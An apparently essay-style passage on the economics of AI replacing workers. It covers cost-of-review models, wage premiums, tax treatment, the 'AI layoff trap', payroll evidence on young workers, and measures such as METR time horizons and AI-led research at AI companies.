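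Suppose employing a clerk costs $200 a day and using AI instead costs $220, and that the AI's daily cost falls by $10 each year. Without monitoring, the AI matches her cost after two years. Monitoring immediately cuts the cost of employing her to $160 a day, including the software. If recordings of her work make the AI's daily cost fall by $40 a year, the AI matches her cost after 18 months, so monitoring has sped up her replacement. If they make it fall by only $20 a year, the AI takes three years to match her cost, so monitoring has delayed her replacement.

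An experiment suggests that AI management could reduce pay a lot. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), people did three ten-minute rounds of an on-screen task while a human or AI manager watched them and gave ratings that determined their pay. The AI rated people more harshly and paid them 40 per cent less than the human managers, but they stayed motivated. Because the task was simple and took only half an hour, the result is weak evidence that people would accept such a cut for years, and the researchers expect resistance if management begins to feel like coercion.

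The effect of recordings probably matters more in the long run. An employer can cut pay only until workers leave, whereas recordings last and an AI company can keep adding to them. The company can also sell a system trained on one employer's staff to employers that have never monitored anyone. Those employers still pay the old wages, so they have the most to gain from automation.

Monitoring may speed up automation by recording how a job is done, or slow it down by helping employers cut pay. No published study seems to have measured these two effects against each other, but researchers could compare similar jobs under different kinds of monitoring. Software that records only when people start, pause and stop may help an employer cut pay, but it provides little data for automating the job. Software that records every step can help with both. If employers automate fully recorded jobs sooner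 than jobs with only timekeeping, the recordings are probably helping them do it. Lower pay is probably protecting jobs with timekeeping if they last longer than unmonitored ones.

Employers that already plan to automate may be more likely to record their staff, which would make recording appear to increase automation more than it does. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying places where a new law, rather than the employer's plans, determined who could be recorded. The Nordic countries would also be a useful comparison, because agreements between unions and employers there have largely fixed the wage for each job across an industry. If employers can't cut pay, monitoring should speed up automation more than in the United States.

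Comparing employers would still miss the effect of systems that AI companies train on recordings of some firms' workers and sell to other firms. To detect it, researchers would need to follow whole occupations and see whether jobs also disappear at firms that never recorded their workers after such a system goes on sale.

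## Whether firms gain by replacing workers

If a machine does a job as well as a worker, an employer need only compare the machine's price with the worker's wage. But AI often makes different mistakes from a person and needs somebody to check its work, so the employer also has to count the cost of checking and of the errors that get through.

### The cost of a task

For a single task, the average cost of using AI is

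*c* = *computing* + *review* + *p* × *E*

where *p* is the chance that an error gets past the reviewer and *E* is what such an error costs the firm.

Suppose an insurance company pays a clerk $40 to assess a claim. AI can do it with $6 of computing, and checking the result takes $10 of a colleague's time. One result in ten still contains an error, which costs $50 to correct. The average cost is $6 + $10 + $5, or $21, so the company saves $19 per claim. If each error costs $300, perhaps because the company pays a false claim, the average cost rises to $46, and the company does better to keep the clerk on the task.

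| Costs per claim | Computing | Review | Expected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost $50 | $6 | $10 | 10% of $50 = $5 | $21 |
| Errors cost $300 | $6 | $10 | 10% of $300 = $30 | $46 |
| The same, with free computing | $0 | $10 | 10% of $300 = $30 | $40 |
| The same, with half as many errors | $6 | $10 | 5% of $300 = $15 | $31 |
| The same, with more careful review | $6 | $20 | 3% of $300 = $9 | $35 |

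When errors are expensive, cheaper computing makes little difference. Even if computing were free, using AI would cost the company $40 a claim, the same as paying the clerk. Halving the error rate would save the company $9 a claim compared with paying her.

These figures are for a clerk who makes no mistakes and a company that pays for all its errors. If 4 per cent of the clerk's assessments contained a $300 error, she would cost $52 and AI would be cheaper at $46. If she made no mistakes but customers bore $250 of each $300 AI error, AI would cost the company only $21, so it would automate, although the full cost would still be $46.

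The company may also have to spend money before it can use AI. If connecting the system to its records costs $100,000, a saving of $19 a claim covers that cost after about 5,300 claims. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year would recover the cost in under six weeks, but one with 500 would need more than ten years.

### Jobs with few tasks

Firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks because, as Imas points out, they save a worker's whole wage only when no human tasks are left. A large company with five bookkeepers can gain sooner. If AI takes over one of the five equally time-consuming tasks they all do, the company can divide the remaining work among four of them. A small firm with one bookkeeper gains only if it cuts her hours or has other work for her.

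Jobs with few tasks are also easier to automate completely. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of mastering each task within five years, independently of the others. It then has a 64 per cent chance of mastering both tasks in a two-task job. For a job with eight tasks, about as many as Imas counts in management consulting, the chance of mastering them all is only 17 per cent. The real gap is probably smaller, because a better model often improves at several tasks at once.

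Imas considers warehouse jobs especially vulnerable, since many consist of little more than picking, packing and moving goods. Some companies outside the United States have already designed warehouses for machines and run them around the clock with very few people. Imas also warns that a job can be at risk before anyone uses AI in it, because an employer may not bother to automate part of a narrow job if it expects to be able to automate all of it soon.

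### When replacement fails

In the insurance example where errors cost little, AI stops being worthwhile if review costs $30 a claim instead of $10, because the total rises to $41. Many employers seem to have underestimated the cost of review. Careerminds, which sells career-transition services, surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs over the previous year. According to the Chinese site 虎嗅网, 54.6 per cent found that layoffs due to AI had not been worth it, because the systems needed more human oversight than expected. Only 8.4 per cent said the change had fully met expectations and they would do it the same way again.

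The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. A little over a year later, its chief executive admitted that its cuts had gone too far, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after calls to its staff rose when it introduced an AI telephone service.

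Ford is the best-known case, though some accounts exaggerate it. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford let its veteran engineers go and then put 350 of them back on quality checks in June. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 experienced engineers over three years, many but not all of them former employees. Both quote a Ford vice president who said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and a list of design requirements would be enough. Ford's chief executive said the change had saved hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs and recalls.

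A firm should consider the cost of a failed replacement before it dismisses anyone. If replacing a clerk saves $30,000 when it works and costs $50,000 in severance, lost business and recruitment when it doesn't, the firm gains on average only if the chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. Layoffs may also lead employees the firm wanted to keep to resign. The software company Syndio cut staff in May 2026 to become leaner. Valued employees resigned over the following months, and by August the company had rehired an economist it had laid off.

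Estimates of how often employers change their minds are much less reliable. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports a survey by SHL, a company that sells staff assessments, in which nearly one in five American workers said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back. If that rate held for all American workers, about 30 million people would have been replaced and asked back, yet employers cited AI in only about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025. Many respondents probably meant something milder than losing a job.

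Half of the workers whom employers had asked to return wanted a substantial pay rise. They may not get one, since 虎嗅网 also describes a worker who returned at 40 per cent less pay six weeks after an AI layoff. Most of these failures involved systems from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence that managers underestimate the cost of checking AI output than that today's AI could not do the work.

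### Wage premiums

Even a replacement that saves a company money can leave society worse off. Suppose a company pays a machine operator $40 an hour, she could earn $30 elsewhere, and a new machine does her work for $35. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $10, so together they lose $5. The extra $10 in her wage used up no resources, because it only moved money from the company to her. The machine uses up $35 worth of materials, energy and other people's work to free a worker whose time is worth $30 in her next best job.

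In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that automation tends to eliminate jobs that pay a premium. These premiums come from union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining, or the need to motivate staff whom the employer can't easily watch, such as night guards. They don't include extra pay for danger or scarce skills. If a company could automate either of two equally difficult tasks, it would save more by automating the higher-paid one. Managers can make this choice without wanting to discipline anyone, or even knowing that they are paying a premium.

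Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, covers the United States from 1980 to 2016. It compares 500 groups of workers, divided by education, age, gender and ethnic background, and links them to changes in 49 industries (Dizikes, 2026, *Study*). If automation removes pay premiums, it should hurt the better-paid members of a group more than the worst-paid, who have no premium to lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. Groups exposed to automation also moved out of jobs that people rarely quit, and a low quit rate is a sign that a job pays a premium. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than their next best option.

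They estimate that automation caused 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups. Of this, 42 percentage points came from lower demand for workers whose tasks machines took over, and 10 came from the loss of premiums. Within a group, automation can make pay more equal because it removes the best-paid jobs. The cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but the loss of high-premium jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 per cent.

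These estimates depend on premiums being rigid. If the operator could offer to work for $34, the company would keep her and not waste $35 on a machine. Union contracts and licensing rules often prevent such offers, and the movement of workers out of high-premium jobs suggests that pay did not adjust enough to save their jobs. The data also end before generative AI, which is a stronger reason for caution.

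The waste also arises only when a machine costs less than the worker's wage but more than she could earn elsewhere. With a 35 per cent premium, the machine must cost between 74 and 100 per cent of her wage. If AI did the operator's work for $21 an hour, the company would gain $19 and she would still lose $10, but together they would be $9 better off. Wage premiums are therefore a good explanation of why mediocre automation spread after 1980. They will matter less to firms' decisions if AI becomes far cheaper than the people it replaces, although those people will still lose their premiums.

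### Taxes on people and machines

American employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65 per cent on most wages, so an operator who earns $40 an hour costs her employer about $43. A machine that costs $42 an hour would be cheaper for the company, even though it uses more resources than she does.

The income tax once slightly favoured workers over machines, because a company could deduct wages from its taxable profit at once but had to spread the deduction for a machine over several years. Congress has repeatedly relaxed this rule. The 2025 tax law permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of eligible equipment in the first year if they acquired it after 19 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA*. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) reports that under the previous law they could deduct only 40 per cent immediately in 2025.

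An immediate deduction can cancel the tax on an investment's return. Suppose a company buys a $100,000 machine that brings in $110,000 a year later. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, the deduction saves $21,000, so the machine costs $79,000 after the deduction. The company pays 21 per cent tax on the $110,000 and keeps $86,900, which is 10 per cent more than $79,000. It would earn the same 10 per cent with no corporate tax. If it also borrowed the money and deducted the interest, the tax system could subsidise the purchase.

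Whether this favours machines over people is disputed. The Cato Institute (2026) rejects the claim that the American tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. Shareholders do pay further tax on dividends, and employers may pass payroll taxes on to workers through lower wages. The Tax Foundation argues that immediate deductions help businesses grow and hire more people. They can, since they cover tools that workers use, such as an electrician's diagnostic tool. But they also cover a robot that replaces a welder, so the tax code does not encourage businesses to buy tools for workers rather than machines that replace them.

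The recent change is probably too small to alter many decisions. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it reduced the cost of using business assets by 2.3 per cent, enough to raise investment by 1.4 per cent. A machine that cost $40.50 an hour would now cost $39.57, less than a $40 wage, but one that cost $45 would still cost more. The effect on AI may be smaller still, because most companies rent AI instead of buying the chips and benefit only if the data centre's owner lowers its prices. In the insurance example, a 2.3 per cent cut in the price of computing would save 14 cents a claim.

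The economist Simon Johnson has suggested considering a tax on computing to slow automation, but this faces the same difficulty. A 50 per cent tax would raise the cost of assessing a claim with AI from $21 to $24, still far below the $40 it costs with a clerk.

### Lost customers

Workers are also customers, so firms that lay them off may reduce each other's sales. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*, released in March 2026 and revised in June. In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides how many of its workers to replace. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves by replacing workers but bears only a share of the resulting loss in sales.

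Suppose a worker earns $40 and AI does the same work for $32, including the cost of checks and errors, so replacing him saves $8. He recovers $10 from a new job or benefits, which leaves him $30 worse off. He used to spend 80 per cent of his pay on these firms' products, so together they lose $24 in sales. The table shows what one firm gains or loses by replacing him.

| Number of firms | Saving | Firm's share of lost sales | Firm's gain | Loss to its rivals |
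|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $24 | −$16 | $0 |
| 2 | $8 | $12 | −$4 | $12 |
| 4 | $8 | $6 | $2 | $18 |
| 12 | $8 | $2 | $6 | $22 |

In every row, the firms together lose $16 when one of them replaces a worker, but with four or more firms, the one that replaces the worker gains. If all four firms in a market do this, each saves $8 but loses $24 in sales, $6 from its own decision and $18 from its rivals'. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two states with drones. Competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears less of the damage it does, although competition usually protects customers from firms' selfish decisions.

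In practice some tasks are harder to automate than others. If the cost of fitting AI into each further task rises steadily, firms automate only part of their work. The share they choose, *a*, and the share that would maximise their joint profit, *a*\*, are

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* and *a*\* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the sales lost per task, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how steeply the fitting cost rises. With *s* at $28, *ℓ* at $14, *k* at $56 and a very large number of firms, they automate half their tasks, although a quarter would be best for them.

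When AI produces more than a worker, it can add to the problem by giving each firm a chance to take customers from the others. If all firms adopt it, these gains cancel out. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, notes that firms that automate often increase their sales and employment relative to competitors. He warns that this does not show the effect on the whole economy, since a growing firm may be taking business from others.

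### Whether only a tax would help

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies for the lost-sales problem:

- Retraining reduces the lost sales by helping people find new jobs, but it solves the problem only if they recover all their lost income.
- A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it leaves the decision unchanged. It can even attract more firms into the market and so worsen the problem.
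- A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either. In the four-firm case, a 30 per cent tax cuts the $2 gain to $1.40, which is still a gain.
- Giving workers a share of profits returns some money to customers, but not enough, because they spend part of it elsewhere.
- Firms could agree to hold back, but each would gain $2 by breaking the agreement, and rivals can't easily see how much it has automated.
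- A tax on each automated task can make the firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. With four firms the right tax is $18, which turns the $2 gain into a $16 loss, the same as the loss to all four together.

This is a good argument for the tax if the lost sales are real. Part of the money may come back, because owners can spend or invest what they save on wages. If they put it into new buildings, construction workers earn more and spend more. In the model's basic version, owners buy nothing from these firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners spend less of any extra income on everyday goods, and that a company that makes cheap clothes can't quickly start making yachts.

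They also accept that in an economy without obstacles, interest rates would fall until someone borrowed and spent the owners' extra savings. Total demand would then recover, and the tax would have nothing to correct. They think demand would be lost if interest rates were already near zero or if laid-off workers could not borrow against future earnings. Both conditions are plausible in a deep slump, but the model covers only one period and has no interest rate, so it can't show how often they hold.

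The size of the loss also depends on how broadly a sector is defined. An insurance worker spends very little of her pay on insurance. If she spent 2 per cent of her pay on it instead of 80 per cent, insurers would lose only 60 cents in sales for each $8 they saved, so even a cartel of insurers would want to replace her. Supermarkets and landlords would bear most of the loss. The model is therefore more convincing for the whole mass market than for any single industry, and a tax that made insurers pay only for each other's losses would be far too low.

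Lower prices also help customers. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before and cut prices until they sell it all, so anyone who still has an income can buy more with it. The total loss includes the firms' lower revenue but leaves out the customers' gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in the version of the model where AI raises output.

The case for the tax changes again if AI becomes very cheap. At $10 a task instead of $32, AI would save firms $30 for every $24 of lost sales, so firms would gain even if all of them automated. Workers would still lose their wages, and in that case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Even while AI costs more than this, taxing automation in only one country could push it abroad. They describe their result as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis, and suggest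 looking for industries where mass layoffs and falling profits occur together.

### Losing the jobs that train experts

A company that replaces its junior staff with AI may save money now but run short of experienced people later. That may not deter it, because it doesn't get the full benefit of training them. An accountancy firm that spends three years teaching a graduate can lose her to a rival the week after she qualifies. If every firm reasons this way, they may all train too few people.

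*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that an economy can lose experts even without this problem. In its model, people can enter a career in which junior work qualifies them for senior work, or take a job that needs no experience. Automating the junior tasks lowers junior pay, but it raises senior pay because cheap help makes seniors more productive. If the machines cost only slightly less than the juniors, there is almost no overall gain, so seniors gain about as much as juniors lose.

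Suppose the career pays $40,000 a year in the first half of working life and $90,000 in the second, while the other job pays $60,000 throughout. A young woman values a dollar of later pay at 70 cents today. The career is worth $40,000 + $63,000, or $103,000, to her, and the other job is worth $102,000, so she chooses the career. Automation then moves $10,000 from junior pay to senior pay. The career is now worth $30,000 + $70,000, or $100,000, so she takes the other job. The career would still have paid her more in total over both halves, so the economy loses output as well as a future expert.

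Large savings from automation can outweigh the loss of future experts, since they raise output by more than those experts would have added. A ban on automation would also hurt people who are already senior when it arrives, because they get the higher pay without ever having earned the lower junior wage.

US data on robots fit the model fairly well. Asriyan and colleagues found that industries in which robots mostly took over junior tasks had larger falls in employment, an older workforce, and a wider pay gap between younger and older workers. They calculate that realistic savings from robots still raised total output, but that people leaving the labour force cancelled almost all the growth in measured national income that this would have brought.

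AI can teach beginners, and it may eventually do senior work, although the main version of the model assumes it can't. A shortage of experienced accountants would matter much less if AI could sign off the accounts. A company that stops hiring juniors today is therefore relying either on AI being able to do senior work before its current experts retire or on hiring experts trained elsewhere.

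## How much work AI has replaced, and how fast that is changing

If companies are giving AI the work they used to give juniors, payroll records should show fewer young people in the jobs AI does well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), checks this using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compares how employment changed in each.

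### The gap among young workers

They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Young people in exposed jobs did much worse. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Exposed employment was therefore at 89 per cent of its starting level, when keeping pace would have put it at 110 per cent. The shortfall is

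1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

or 19 per cent. This is more than the actual fall in jobs because it includes growth that never happened. Of every 1,000 workers in this age group in November 2022, about 570 had exposed jobs and 430 did not. By June 2026 there were about 507 in exposed jobs and 473 in the rest, so the total had slipped only to 980. Exposed jobs would have needed to reach 627 to keep pace, which is 120 more than there were.

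Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the people in the data. So even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the missing jobs would be less than about 1.2 per cent of employment at these firms. The true number may be lower, because the comparison can count one person twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a cook lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the jobs used as the benchmark.

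Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes mainly from hiring, as with the surgery that never advertises its receptionist's post. Fewer people have left or lost jobs since 2022, and among young workers this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic classifies requests by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure, a moderately large difference, had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for ages 22 to 25. Where users mostly work with the model, young people's employment did not fall in this way, and employment of workers over 40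 grew slightly faster. This pattern is consistent with AI substituting for beginners and complementing senior workers. However, the data cover only one company's product, and Claude did the classifying.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Slower growth would be expected if employers were using the threat of replacement to hold down wages, but the difference was small. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which employers may have cut.

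### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptions and don't claim that AI caused them. One reason is that employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its starting level. The end of the boom doesn't explain this further decline, which has continued for more than three years. Slower changes, such as remote work or worse schooling during the pandemic, might still explain it.

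Without adjustments, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that figure to 9 points. The lower estimate is better if graduates have had a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the higher estimate is better. It is hard to tell from the data which is better, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

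Other explanations look weaker, though remote work is more contested. The gap barely changes when the researchers exclude technology companies or account for rising interest rates, which hit trades such as construction that have little exposure to AI. Lambert and Schindler found in online career profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

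The most serious doubt is about how large the gap is nationally. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. At the ADP firms it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The ADP panel has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the economists' summary of the research, attributes the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

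AI probably caused some of the gap. Interest rates or remote work would be unlikely to hurt only young workers, and mainly in occupations where people hand their tasks to a chatbot. But the 19 per cent figure comes from one group of firms, and the national figure could be far smaller.

### Evidence from other countries

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Permanent staff are hard to dismiss in France, so employers would probably cut hiring first whatever the cause.

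Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little AI exposure, which suggests a general slump. The United States has had a hiring slump too, which could by itself explain part of the American gap. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so more people start them at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze would hit that age group harder in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

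*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about whether they used chatbots, and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. It found no measurable effect on either, and users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time. This is better evidence of chatbots' effects than a comparison of occupations, because the researchers knew who used them. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents worked well.

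### Freelancers, and what a dollar of AI replaces

Payroll data on full-time employees can't show what happens to freelancers, whom a client can replace without dismissing anyone. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied spending on freelancers using records from Ramp, an American company that handles businesses' card payments and expenses. The firms that, before ChatGPT's release, had spent the largest share of their budgets on freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr adopted AI earlier than others and cut their spending on freelancers. Among the most exposed firms, AI spending rose by about three cents for every dollar that freelance spending fell.

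Three cents is so little that some of the lost freelance work may have stopped or moved to the firms' own staff. If AI did most of that work, though, judging AI's main use by what buyers spend would understate labour substitution. A client who replaces $1,000 of freelance work with $30 of AI adds only $30 to spending on AI, about one thirty-third of the value of the work replaced.

### What announced layoffs count

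Newspapers often measure AI's effect by the layoffs that employers blame on it. The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tallies announced cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025, or under 5 per cent.

These numbers are good evidence of what employers say about their layoffs, but much weaker evidence of what AI did. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Another may dismiss staff to pay for data centres, so AI is the reason for the layoffs but has not taken over the work. A third may replace people with software and call it a restructuring to avoid bad publicity. There is no reason to expect these overcounts and undercounts to cancel out.

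The tally also covers only a small part of the labour market. American employers lay off or discharge around 20 million people in an ordinary year, mostly without an announcement. If the effect on young workers comes from reduced hiring, as the ADP data suggest, the tally misses it completely, because companies don't announce hires they never made. Layoffs may still become more important. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

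### How fast AI is getting better at paid work

The employment data cover what firms did with AI up to June 2026. Two measures of what AI can do have risen much faster.

The first comes from the evaluation group METR. In March 2025, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person takes, whatever time the model needs. METR's researchers fit a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

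*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, most of a working week, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

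An employer usually needs more than an even chance of success. If *k* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people 6¾ hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take them about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the times were new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, and an employee who knows the company's systems would often be quicker.

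METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that most human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

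METR also gave models some tasks that need judgement, such as designing tests that its own researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of these tests useful. Newer models came closer, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

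The second measure, the Remote Labor Index, is closer to ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

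A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is good only at tests. Still, each project comes with a finished brief and the files attached. The index leaves out winning clients, working out what they want and dealing with their complaints, as well as any work that can't be done at a computer.

### Automating AI research

AI companies have the newest models and staff who know how to use them, so the effects of capable AI on work should appear there first. These companies' own reports differ on how much work AI has taken over.

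OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks set by OpenAI's staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

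The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Most employers could not afford that much for every employee.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae.

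In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic's situation may be more similar than it sounds. If an engineer describes a change, Claude writes it and the engineer sends it back twice, Anthropic can count the code as Claude's, while Google would count the change as one that needed a person. Google's account had also shifted by late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

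METR, an outside organisation, assessed one of these companies in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's published estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

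Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but progress only doubled. More code isn't always better code, and the rest of research takes time too. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on programming. Even if AI did the programming instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so the company would be at most twice as fast. The people who do the remaining work would become more valuable, as in O-ring automation, until AI could do that work as well.

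### Why employment changes more slowly than AI

The measures in this table cover different periods, but the employment gap is clearly the slowest to move.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Software task that AI completes half the time | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Freelance projects done as well as a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
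| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic research led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Employment shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs | 15% (July 2025) | 19% (June 2026) |

The shortfall doesn't seem to have grown faster as the models improved. It grew by 15 points in the 32 months after ChatGPT's release, or about 0.47 points a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, or about 0.36 a month. The apparent slowdown may be due to rounding.

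Adoption can lag behind capability because AI often has to pass a threshold before it is worth using. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $200 for an animation. Having AI try first and checking the result costs $50, and if the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. If *s* is the chance of success, the average cost in dollars is

*c* = 50 + (1 − *s*) × 200

which is below $200 only if *s* is above 25 per cent. At the 2.5 per cent success rate of October 2025, trying AI first would cost $245. At 21 per cent, roughly GPT-6 Astra's score, it would cost $208. At Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent it costs $167. The first improvement, an eightfold one, would not have changed what this client did, whereas the second, a mere doubling, would. A long period with little adoption is therefore weak evidence that the next period will be the same.

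Employment lags behind adoption because many firms would rather not dismiss people. Suppose an office has 100 clerks, 12 per cent of whom leave each year, and AI takes over 30 per cent of the work overnight. If the firm only stops hiring, it has 88 clerks after one year, 77 after two and 68 after three, so it takes almost three years to get down to the 70 it needs. In the meantime it dismisses nobody but hires no beginners, which is much like the pattern in the ADP data. The adjustment is even slower when fewer people quit, as has happened in America since 2022.

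Workers also vary in how much they use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some estimates that nearly half of American workers had used generative AI, but those estimates include both people who ask a chatbot to reword an email and people who hand it a whole project.

### Physical work

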